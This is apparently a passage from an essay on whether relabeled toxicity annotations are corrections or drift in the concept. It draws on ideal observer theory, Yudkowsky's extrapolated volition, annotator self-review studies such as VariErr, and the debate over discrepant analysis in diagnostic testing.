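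His method works from easy cases to hard ones. The first step is to collect considered judgments on familiar cases and look for principles that would lead any competent person to the same verdict in each case. The second is to check whether those principles also settle the hard cases in a way that nearly all competent judges accept. For toxicity, this would mean writing a guideline from the clear comments and applying it to the disputed ones, instead of asking a panel about the disputed ones directly.

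The last of the seven conditions prevents circular reasoning, because verdicts that people reached by applying a principle can't support that principle. The retina specialists agreed more often after refining their definitions, but they were applying those definitions, so their agreement was no evidence that the definitions were right.

Rawls also let principles overturn judgments. For example, people often blame someone for a trait the person could not have changed by choice, and many withdraw the blame when they see that it conflicts with a rule they accept. Rawls later used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together after the person has revised each to fit the other.

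When judges can revise either a label or the rule behind it, drift in the concept can go unnoticed. Suppose a judge calls the comment about "assloads of animated shorts" toxic because of the vulgar word, then remembers that a toxic comment must also be likely to drive someone away, and corrects the label. Another judge who notices the same conflict might keep the label and drop the requirement about driving people away. Each judge's label now fits their rule, but the second judge has changed the concept.

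In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) states the general idea that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then sets out what this leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Michael Smith (1989), who defended a dispositional theory of rightness in the same symposium, lists Firth's ideal observer among the related views.

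For relabels, it matters a lot who "we" are. Lewis denies that his theory implies that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort". A similar theory of toxicity would face the same problem more acutely. If "we" means whoever is available to ask, the new labels become true whenever everyone's dispositions shift together. "We" has to mean the people who held the original concept if such a shift could count as drift.

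### What people would want if they knew more

AI researchers have used the idealized judge in proposals for what a very capable AI system should aim at. People who try to write down the right goals will probably get some wrong, so under indirect normativity they instead give the system a procedure for working out what the goals should be.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity, proposing that an AI system act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes converge and agree. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the proposal as superposing the possible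 reflective equilibria of the whole human species and looking for the result with the most coherent support.

Yudkowsky was writing about goals, but the same idealizations can be applied to labels, where their effects differ. One is knowing more, which the outsider needed in the case of the two brothers. Another is becoming the person one wishes to be, which is riskier because it can change the standard. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred really wants. By the same reasoning, a moderator who wishes to be more tolerant might stop finding "clown" rude once that wish came true. Even if the change improved the moderator, it wouldn't show that the old label was false.

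Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. Spread means the result is unpredictable, and muddle means the person's wishes contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from a result they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible.

He advises people helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. An early AI system should not guess when spread and muddle are too high, but could leave the problem pending and call a programmer. Both rules would suit labelling. Engineers could call a relabel a correction only if the original annotators would readily accept it after hearing the new facts, and leave the item open if nobody can predict what they would say.

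Paul Christiano's version of indirect normativity defines the goal as whatever a hypothetical person would settle on after very long reflection with abundant computing power. In a related scheme, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. One copy could look into what a slang word meant in 2020 while another reads the whole thread. The scheme could give the labeler almost unlimited time and patience, but every copy starts with the same concept of toxicity, so if that concept has drifted, all the copies share the drift.

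Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019) also aim for the answers that people would endorse after reflection. They discuss training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, which might help the judge reach such answers in a limited time. They propose testing the idea first with people in all the roles.

### Informing the original annotators or the present judges

In the question "What would people say if they were fully informed?", "people" can mean those who held the original concept or those now judging. If the concept has changed, the answer can depend on which group is meant.

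Suppose that in 2026 someone posts a long message about caring for a dying father, and a stranger replies, "Lovely paragraph. Which chatbot wrote it?" The old detector labels the reply toxic, and the retrained one labels it non-toxic. Suppose also, as before, that Jigsaw's published definition fixes the original concept, and that judges now apply "toxic" only to attacks on groups.

| Judges | Information | Concept | Label |
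|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators of 2020 | The reply, read with the knowledge of 2020 | original | non-toxic |
| Annotators of 2020 | Also what chatbots can now write, what the question implies, and that such replies often drive people away | original | toxic |
| Judges of 2026 | The same full information | present | non-toxic |

In early 2020, few annotators would have seen a chatbot that could write a convincing paragraph, so the question would have seemed odd but harmless. If they had known that it accuses a grieving person of faking the message, they would have called it disrespectful and likely to make that person leave. Today's judges also know this and agree that the question is nasty, but they don't count it as toxic because it doesn't attack anyone's group.

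The new label is therefore drift, even if every informed judge in 2026 supports it. In the notation above, a relabel is a correction if the new label matches V(x, original annotators, present information, P, 2020) and the old one doesn't. Today's judges can certify a correction only if they still hold the original concept or can apply it in place of their own.

The uninformed reaction from 2020 matches the present verdict, but for a different reason. The annotators of 2020 would have said "non-toxic" because they lacked a fact, while the judges of 2026 say it because their standard is narrower. An engineer who compared only these two responses would wrongly conclude that the concept had stayed the same.

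The imagined briefing has to give the original annotators new facts without changing their concept of toxicity. They can learn the fact that people in 2026 use "toxic" only for attacks on groups, but they mustn't adopt that usage themselves. One test is whether the briefing would change their other labels. If they would relabel an old insult that doesn't involve chatbots and about which they have learned nothing new, the briefing has probably changed their concept.

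A reformer could object that the original concept may be the wrong standard. Ben-Moshe, building on Adam Smith, describes two kinds of impartial spectator. A societal spectator knows the facts and applies a society's standards fairly. A universal spectator can also judge those standards, and can find that a whole society is wrong, for example about slavery. The informed annotators of 2020 resemble a societal spectator, so their verdict can show that a label was false under the original concept. A universal spectator might show that the concept needed replacing. That can be a good reason to change many labels, but it doesn't make the old labels false under the original concept.

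The line isn't always sharp, because facts alone can sometimes change a moral verdict. One of Ben-Moshe's examples is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. People told Newton that Africans deserved little compassion because parents and children in Africa commonly sold one another, and he answered that he had never heard of a single instance. Anyone who had withheld compassion only because of that claim could change their mind without adopting a new standard.

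### Defining "ideal" without the answer

If ideal conditions are defined as whatever makes a judge give the right label, then the claim that the right label is the one an ideal judge would give is trivially true. Ben-Moshe rules out defining the conditions by their results for this reason, and Rawls likewise refuses to define competent judges by their verdicts. Rawls instead picks traits that experience has shown to help people find things out, such as intelligence and a willingness to reconsider. He contrasts this with ideologies, which treat the members of a race or class as the only competent judges, although membership has no known connection with gaining knowledge.

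This reply works well for diagnosing disease from retinal photographs. Researchers can test whether a sharper image or a longer look helps specialists find lesions that a later scan confirms, without knowing in advance which photographs show disease. There is no comparable test for rudeness. We can't use one to decide whether the ideal judge of an insult would be thick-skinned or sensitive, and calling either trait a bias assumes that we already know roughly how rude the insult is.

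Ben-Moshe accepts a limited version of this charge. Smith's account presupposes that moral judgment is impartial, but only in a modest sense that even slaveholders accept when they weigh one another's interests. People come to see later that this impartiality should extend to everyone. A defender of the ideal labeler can similarly take some conditions from the concept itself. Under Jigsaw's definition, a toxic comment is likely to make you leave a discussion, so a good judge has to know how readers of that discussion behave. This rules out many judges, but it doesn't determine how sensitive the "you" is supposed to be.

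Philosophers still dispute whether idealization is worthwhile. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, Reitsma (2026) criticises an account of reasons that relies on an idealized agent and offers a simpler form of subjectivism as an alternative.

Even a well-defined ideal judge might be useless if nobody could know its verdict. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) replies that we can predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its standpoint, just as we can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. The theory sets a standard, and people don't have to imagine being omniscient to apply it. They can use any method that works, including talking to others who may notice their biases. Kawall adds that we can know the observer's reaction without being certain of it or knowing that we know it.

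This is a good defence of the claim that people can have moral knowledge, but it helps less with certification. We can check predictions about bats by watching them, but we can't check predictions about an ideal observer that way. A reviewer whose guesses happen to be reliable may well know that a relabel is a correction, but an engineer who has to rely on the reviewer needs some evidence that the guesses are reliable.

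### The same judge can end in two places

The result of reflection can also depend on the order in which a judge meets the arguments. In a toy version of reflective equilibrium, a judge starts with labels for three comments and then considers two principles, one after the other. If a principle fits at least two of the three current labels, the judge adopts it and changes any label that doesn't fit.

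| Comment | Starting label | "Toxic if it swears at someone" | "Toxic if it belittles someone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a bloody idiot." | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| "Not everyone can be clever, dear." | toxic | non-toxic | toxic |
| "Only you could burn a salad." | non-toxic | non-toxic | toxic |

If the judge considers the principle about swearing first, it fits two labels, so the judge adopts it and relabels "Not everyone can be clever, dear" as non-toxic. The principle about belittling then fits only one label, so the judge rejects it. If the judge considers belittling first, the judge relabels the joke about the salad as toxic, and the principle about swearing then fits only one label. The judge starts with the same labels and arguments in both cases but reaches stable positions that differ on two of the three comments.

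Real people don't reason this mechanically, but a panel's conclusions could similarly depend on whether it hears first from the targets of abuse or from users whom a platform banned for joking. Unless some independent fact determines which order is right, more reflection won't necessarily bring the positions together.

The usual reply is to rely on the idealization only where different routes converge, as Yudkowsky does. In the toy case, "You're a bloody idiot" is toxic on both routes, so that label stands, and the other two comments stay open. This rule is sensible, but it may leave open many of the cases that adjudicators most want to settle. Convergence also doesn't prove that the original concept was preserved, because every route could lead away from it.

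### A judge who knows too much

Full information can change the person who receives it. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised this problem for theories that define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed. To compare possible lives, the person would need to know what it is like to live each one. But some experiences are possible only for someone who has not had certain others, and someone who had somehow had them all might be so different that their wishes would have little authority over the original person.

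Toxicity labeling gives an everyday example of this. A moderator who has read a million abusive comments knows as much as almost anyone about what insults look like, what their writers intend and how often readers leave. But the moderator may have become so used to abuse that they barely notice a remark that would upset an ordinary reader. If the original concept depends on ordinary readers' reactions, this experience makes the moderator a poor stand-in for those readers, even though it also makes the moderator the best-informed judge.

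The obvious fix is to change the moderator's question from "Do you find this rude?" to "Would an ordinary reader in 2020 have found it rude, if they had known the context?" The moderator then uses their knowledge to predict someone else's reaction. The prediction can still be wrong, and it depends on who counts as an ordinary reader, but it no longer depends on whether the moderator's own reaction has dulled.

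Yudkowsky has a different safeguard for judges who have moved far from their starting point. He gives distant future selves more power to stop something than to demand it. If they attached enormous value to cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that might be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. Under the same rule, a very sophisticated judge's objection could put a relabel on hold, but the judge's approval wouldn't be enough to make the change if the original annotators couldn't follow the reasons.

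### What a real procedure can copy

Real projects can meet parts of the ideal. More time reduces oversights, and reading the full thread shows whether two users are brothers. Opposing arguments can expose a bias that a judge cannot see alone, but only if someone on the panel doesn't share it. Extra information doesn't necessarily satisfy Rawls's condition that all sides have a chance to speak. The doctors in Cecil and Freedman's study read comments from people who had reported an error, but those comments gave only one side of the case.

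A project can also test whether the order of the arguments affects the verdicts by giving half the panel the arguments in reverse. If the two halves reach different verdicts more often than chance would explain, further discussion in a single order would only have hidden that effect.

The original annotators are the hardest part to supply, because nobody can brief them as they were in 2020, and they may have changed since then along with everyone else. Experiments on whether considered judgments stay stable help show how far to trust them. The closest substitute is to give present-day judges the original instructions, the original examples and each annotator's separate ratings, and ask what those annotators would say about the new case. This question is harder than "Is this toxic?", and the judges need to answer it by reasoning from the old material rather than from their own reaction.

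Adjudicators should also record why the label changed. This helps readers distinguish a fact the original annotators could have used, such as "The two users are brothers," from a new rule they could not have used, such as "We no longer count personal insults." If the reason is a fact, anyone can ask whether it would have changed the original annotators' label.

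## Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

If each item has one correct label, then when two people disagree about an item, at least one of them is wrong. Perspectivists don't make that assumption, but they still want to remove errors. One way they can find errors is to ask annotators for their reasons and later check whether the annotators still accept those reasons.

### Letting annotators reject their own labels

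Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried this on natural language inference. In this task, an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers drew 500 items from a dataset made up of cases that had divided earlier annotators. Four annotators, one of them the paper's first author, then followed this procedure:

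1. Working alone, each annotator gives an item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each. Anyone who finds no label suitable can answer "I don't know".
2. At least a month passes.
3. Each annotator sees everyone's labels and explanations for the item, including their own, without names. For each explanation, they say whether it makes sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know".
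4. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it approves their own explanation for it.

A label that three people gave therefore survives if even one of them still stands by it.

The first round produced 1,933 explanations for 878 labels, or about 1.8 different labels per item. In the second round, the annotators approved 89 percent of their own explanations. That left 129 labels, or 15 percent, with no remaining support from the people who gave them. The other 749 survived, an average of 1.5 per item, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. (The paper also says that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That figure must include rejected explanations whose labels survived, since 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items.)

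In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and all four annotators later approved their explanations. One chose entailment, but all four later rejected that annotator's explanation. The fourth chose contradiction because the stated price is 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three approved it.

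The "contradiction" label therefore counts as an error here, even though most of the annotator's colleagues would have kept it. The annotator was right to withdraw it, because the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest.

The procedure lets researchers measure reflective endorsement by testing whether people stand by a label after time has passed and they have read other people's reasons. It allows an item to keep two labels, since both may be right.

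When annotators reject their own earlier reasons for a label, that is good evidence that the label was a mistake, and better evidence than a vote against it. It doesn't show that the new label is right, which requires a separate reason that holds up. The method also works only if the original annotators can be asked again, so it can't be used on the 2020 labels in RealToxicityPrompts, which a model produced.

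### Could anyone else have found these errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of each method's top 100 labels the annotators had themselves rejected.

| Ranking method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| A small model's low confidence in the label during training | 24 |
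| Few of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 35 |
| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4 found the explanations unconvincing | 46 |
| The other annotators approved few of the explanations | 47 |

Even the best method in the table was wrong about more than half of its top 100 labels, because the annotators still stood by at least one explanation for each of those labels. Unpopular labels are more likely to be errors, but many aren't. Counting how many of the four annotators chose a label also has a built-in advantage, because a label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it rejects it, which takes one rejection for a label that one person gave and four for a label that all four gave.

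GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger, so its score doesn't show how well an automatic check could do now. GPT-4 could also read the explanations, which the small model couldn't.

The wording of a sentence seems to give little help in telling errors from other disagreements. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) compared hypotheses with and without words such as "not", "few" and "most" in 498 of the same items. The share of errors showed no detectable difference, even though these words change which conclusions follow from a sentence. An engineer therefore can't assume an old label was a mistake just because the sentence contains such a word.

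### A mistake defended and a mind changed

Self-rejection misses any mistake that an annotator still defends. In the second round, 332 explanations lacked approval from a majority of the other annotators, while 221 lacked approval from their own writers. The gap was especially large for the neutral label. Of the 153 neutral explanations that lacked at least one of these approvals, 92 had their writer's approval but not the majority's.

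Some of those 92 may be mistakes, and others may be sound readings that most people missed. Treating an explanation as an error whenever colleagues reject it would bring back majority voting, which makes it hard to recognise when only one person is right.

Annotators also differ in how readily they reject their own explanations. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model and found large differences between annotators but almost none between items. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7 percent of their own explanations. The figure rises to about 21 percent for someone one standard deviation more self-critical and falls to about 2 percent for someone one standard deviation less so. These estimates are rough because they come from four people, but they suggest that whether a label counts as an error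 depends heavily on who gave it.

The opposite problem is that drift can look like a correction. Suppose an annotator labels "You write like a drunk toddler. Give up." toxic, explaining that it is rude and likely to make its target leave. A month later, the annotator counts only attacks on groups as toxic and rejects the earlier explanation. If nobody else gave the label, the procedure records it as an error, even though it was correct under Jigsaw's published definition. Reading colleagues' explanations could cause such a shift, because it shows annotators what others count as toxic.

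The first explanation follows the published definition, so it would help a later reader notice the problem. But annotators in the second round don't explain their rejections, so a reader can't tell a misreading from a new standard by their answers alone.

### When one person accepts both labels

Annotators in VariErr could give an item several labels, but most projects make people choose one. This hides what Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call rating indeterminacy, in which a single person regards more than one answer as reasonable (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). It can arise because the item lacks context or because the definition is incomplete.

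They compare a forced choice with a response set, which is the set of answers a person finds acceptable. In an invented example, 100 people judge three comments that an old detector labelled toxic and a retrained one labels non-toxic. Those who accept both answers split evenly when forced to choose.

| Comment | Accept only "toxic" | Accept both | Accept only "non-toxic" | Forced answers (toxic / non-toxic) | Labels at least half accept |
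|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 / 10 | toxic |
| B | 20 | 50 | 30 | 45 / 55 | both |
| C | 25 | 40 | 35 | 45 / 55 | both |

If we score the detectors against the majority of forced answers, the old one is right only on comment A and the new one is right on B and C. Retraining therefore appears to have helped, with two corrections and one new error. If we instead count a label as right when at least half of the people accept it, the old detector is right on all three comments and the new one is still wrong on A. The changes on B and C are then not corrections, because they replaced one acceptable label with another.

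We cannot recover the response sets from the forced answers alone. A split of 45 to 55 could also come from 45 people who accept only "toxic" and 55 who accept only "non-toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, recovery is possible only if the instructions tell people what to answer when several options seem right. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option for those cases is enough.

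They estimate how much this can matter in a case study of five language models that judged the toxicity of online comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with people's forced answers. But it scored only 0.55 on how consistently a model's decisions to treat comments as toxic match people's, while Mistral Small scored 0.84. Choosing a model by forced answers therefore lowered performance by about 34 percent.

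The dataset contains only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. The 34 percent loss is based on a share of 30 percent. If the true share were 20 percent, Claude would be the better choice, by 0.68 to 0.52. They consider 30 percent plausible because the two models that matched people best showed shares of 32 and 44 percent, but this is weak evidence about what people would accept. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports a loss of up to 31 percent across nine models and the 11 rating tasks in their wider comparison.

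If people who hold the original concept accept both the old and the new label, a relabel may be an undetermined case, depending on why they accept both. A doctor looking at a blurred photograph of a retina might find both "diseased" and "healthy" reasonable, although the retina is one or the other. A sharper photograph would help there. If people accept both labels because the definition doesn't determine which one applies, more evidence about the item won't help.

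### What the instructions count as a mistake

Whether an answer is a mistake also depends on what the annotator was asked. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks for people's own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts. They chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

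The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, two annotators in this group agreed on 74 percent of the posts. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to alpha for several annotators, was 0.20. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. Two annotators in this group agreed on 94 percent of the posts on average, and kappa was 0.78.

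The third group got the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. This group agreed on 73 percent of the posts, with a kappa of 0.15, so the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal feelings. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views.

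Under descriptive instructions, an answer is a mistake if it misreports what the annotator thinks, for example because they misread the post or clicked the wrong button, so a rulebook can't show that it is wrong. Under prescriptive instructions, an answer is a mistake if it conflicts with the guidelines, even if the annotator sincerely believes it. When annotators disagree under these instructions, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't settle the case.

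A later panel that applies detailed criteria can't correct a label that recorded someone's feelings, because "I find this hateful" and "This doesn't meet the criteria" can both be true. Many older labels are hard to assess because nobody knows whether the annotator was reporting a feeling or applying criteria. This may be true of Perspective's training labels, since "rude" and "somewhat likely to make a user leave" depend heavily on personal judgment.

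*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label, information that most projects lose. With such a record, anyone could check an old label against the guideline used to assign it.

A similar problem arises when one label records a fact and another records whether something broke a rule, as in the dress-code experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe. Suppose 80 of 100 people say a comment contains an insult, but only 45 of another 100 say it breaks a forum's rule against insults. The majority label is "yes" for the first question and "no" for the second, even if nobody misread anything.

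An engineer who trains a detector on the first kind of label and retrains it on the second will see many labels change from "violation" to "no violation". Reading the comments more carefully won't show whether those changes are corrections, because that depends on whether the original concept was the presence of an insult or a judgment that the rule should apply.

Annotators have even less scope to be wrong in preference data, because they only say which of two answers they like better. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that plain error causes less than a quarter of disagreements, which probably comes from *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Its researchers read 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets and listed the causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes. The annotators had differed over length,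 format and taste, whether a model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better.

This classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case, not on the annotators' reasons, so someone who picked the longer answer because they misread the shorter one looks the same as someone who prefers long answers. The estimate is useful for deciding how to treat a whole dataset of preferences, but it can't show that any particular label was sincere. There is also no reason to expect the same share of errors in toxicity labels or diagnoses.

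### Item, annotator or both

Chew and colleagues offer a statistical framework for separating the sources of disagreement. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

- μ_j, the meaning of the item that people share
- δ_ij, the annotator's own stable reading of that item
- β_j, how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everyone
- ρ_i, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness
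- σ_ijt, passing lapses caused by tiredness or distraction

The traditional view sets δ_ij to zero, so it counts any deviation from μ_j as error. Perspectivists want to keep δ_ij and remove as much of the other deviation as they can.

To see which sources matter in VariErr, Chew and colleagues modelled the second round, in which each annotator judged everyone's explanations:

log-odds of approval = α + item + judge + writer + writer–judge pair

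The pair term captures whether a particular judge is unusually receptive to a particular writer's explanations. The model estimates how much each term varies.

| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Writer of the explanation | 0.02 | 1% |
| Writer–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |

On a typical item, a typical judge approves about 90 percent of explanations. A judge one standard deviation stricter approves about 76 percent, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient approves about 97 percent. By the usual convention for this kind of model, the variance left over in single judgments is about 3.3, which is more than the variance from the four sources combined.

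The table only partly supports Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth does. Items account for much of the variation, and a judge who is strict about everything isn't necessarily reading any particular sentence differently.

The pair term also differs from δ_ij, because it measures whether two people tend to accept each other's reasoning across all items, not whether one of them has a distinctive reading of this one. Some of the pair effect may come from people approving their own explanations, since the 16 pairs include each annotator paired with themselves. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits or training could also produce it. Estimating δ_ij would require a term for each combination of annotator and item, and repeated judgments to distinguish a stable reading from a lapse.

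Their other results depend heavily on how error is defined. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for clear ones. The odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items when they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves. The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used the annotators' answers to decide which items were ambiguous.

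Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe a more general version of this circularity in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Written reasons partly avoid this problem because they are evidence about a label that doesn't depend on how many people chose it.

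A variance breakdown describes a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one relabel is a correction, but it can help engineers decide how much weight to give a particular verdict. When only one judge rejects an old label's explanation, the rejection is weak evidence against the label if that judge rejects a quarter of all explanations, but it deserves a closer look if they reject only 3 percent.

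## What goes wrong when only disputed cases are judged

Having people judge every item again is expensive, so engineers usually send them only the disputed cases, those where the old and new detectors disagree. This shortcut looks harmless because every relabel is a disputed case and the other labels haven't changed. Beyer and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they kept ImageNet's old label without review wherever all their models agreed with it.

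Medical researchers have evaluated new tests for infections this way since at least 1984. They call the method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and since 1996 statisticians have argued about how far to trust it.

### Three sensitivities for one test

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, illustrate the method with 324 specimens from two clinics in China and Taiwan. Researchers there wanted to know how well a test called EIA detects chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. Their reference was cell culture, which almost never reports an infection that isn't there but misses some real ones. Discrepant analysis has four steps:

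1. Run the new test and the reference on every specimen.
2. Where they agree, accept the result.
3. Where they disagree, run a third test, the resolver, and accept its result. Here the resolver was PCR, which looks for the bacterium's DNA.
4. Recalculate the new test's accuracy against the revised results.

| EIA | Culture | Specimens | Positive by PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 20 | not needed |
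| + | − | 7 | 4 |
| − | + | 3 | 2 |
| − | − | 294 | 2 (discrepant analysis skips this check) |

In the formulas below for the new test's sensitivity, the signs show the results of EIA, culture and PCR, in that order. For example, n(+−+) is the number of specimens positive by EIA, negative by culture and positive by PCR.

Against culture alone: n(++) / [n(++) + n(−+)] = 20/23 = 0.870

After resolving the disagreements: [n(++) + n(+−+)] / [n(++) + n(+−+) + n(−++)] = 24/26 = 0.923

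Against a composite standard: [n(++) + n(+−+)] / [n(++) + n(+−+) + n(−+) + n(−−+)] = 24/29 = 0.828

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule that ignores the new test. Alonzo and Pepe count a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, so they need PCR results for all 301 culture-negative specimens, including the 294 that also tested negative by EIA. PCR found two infections among those 294. Discrepant analysis would have missed both because it would not have run PCR on those specimens.

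The sensitivity drops from 0.923 to 0.889 because the composite rule keeps one culture-positive specimen that PCR didn't confirm, and then to 0.828 because of the two missed infections. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294, or about 3 percent, the sensitivity would have been 0.667.

The composite figure may be wrong, since culture and PCR can both miss an infection. Its advantage is that the new test has no part in deciding which specimens count as infected, whereas discrepant analysis retests a specimen only if the new test disagrees with the reference.

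This dependence always favours the new test, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that even resolving disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Suppose a coin decided each disputed specimen in the chlamydia data, with heads meaning "infected". The most likely outcome is three or four heads for the seven specimens positive only by EIA, and one or two for the three positive only by culture. EIA's sensitivity would then be between 0.92 and 0.96, which is about as high as with PCR, or higher.

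### What disputed cases can show

Suppose an old and a new toxicity detector label the same 10,000 comments. Assume for now that the concept of toxicity hasn't changed and that every comment either is or isn't toxic.

| Old label | New label | Comments | Actually toxic | Actually non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | toxic | 700 | 660 | 40 |
| toxic | non-toxic | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| non-toxic | toxic | 100 | 80 | 20 |
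| non-toxic | non-toxic | 8,800 | 160 | 8,640 |

Flawless adjudicators who see only the 500 disputed comments will back the new detector on 380 and the old one on 120. With two possible labels, exactly one detector is right about each disputed comment. On the other 9,500, the detectors are either both right or both wrong, so these comments can't give either of them a lead. The difference in accuracy therefore depends only on the disputed cases:

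accuracy of new − accuracy of old = (380 − 120) / 10,000 = 2.6 percentage points

Judging only the disputed cases can take adjudicators a twentieth of the work and still show which of two tests is right more often, if the resolver is sound. The FDA accepts this but says that disputed cases can't show how much more often. They can show how many more right answers one test gives, because the tests' totals differ by the same amount as their right answers in the disputed cases. But the FDA's limit does hold for most of the other figures that engineers want.

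| | Actual | If every agreed label is assumed right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the old detector | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy of the new detector | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Reduction in errors | 45% | 68% |
| Share of toxic comments the new detector catches | 74% | 89% |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high because both detectors mislabel the same 200 comments. These include 160 toxic comments that both let through, and nobody who reviews only disputed cases will find them.

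The FDA gives a similar example with 220 patients. Two tests disagree about nine of them, and the new test is right about eight. But both tests are wrong about seven others. Resolving only the disagreements makes the new test's sensitivity look like 98 percent when it is 86 percent. (Nine disputes is also a small number. Two equally good tests would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4 percent of the time.)

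Adjudicators make mistakes. Suppose they are right about 80 percent of the disputed comments, whichever detector is right. They will back the new detector on 328 comments and the old one on 172, so they still pick the better detector. But 24 of the 328 relabels they uphold are new errors, and 76 of the 172 they reject were corrections. Their verdicts are therefore much better evidence of which detector is more accurate than of whether any one comment was relabeled correctly.

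Even the comparison between detectors fails if the adjudicators share the new detector's errors, a concern that Alonzo and Pepe single out. Suppose that, of the 400 comments that lost the toxic label, 300 are personal insults that the original concept covers and 100 are harmless. The old detector is then right about 320 disputed comments and the new one about 180. Adjudicators who have come to apply "toxic" only to attacks on groups, as the new detector does, will back the new label on all 400. If they judge the other 100 disputed comments correctly, they will favour the new detector by 480 to 20, even though it is less accurate under the original concept.

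### The argument over discrepant analysis

Some researchers have defended discrepant analysis. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) compares it with using culture alone to assess DNA-based chlamydia tests. They concluded that its estimates of specificity (the share of uninfected specimens that test negative) have only a small bias, generally smaller than with culture alone. They were more cautious about sensitivity, where the result depends critically on whether culture is never wrong about an infection or only very rarely wrong.

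The chlamydia data from China and Taiwan support them on specificity, which is 0.990 both after resolving the disagreements and against the composite standard. Two undetected infections have little effect on specificity, which is calculated from nearly 300 uninfected specimens, but a much larger effect on sensitivity, which is calculated from fewer than 30 infected ones.

Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected even the claim about specificity and called the method unscientific. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the bias under various conditions and found that it usually makes a test look better than it is.

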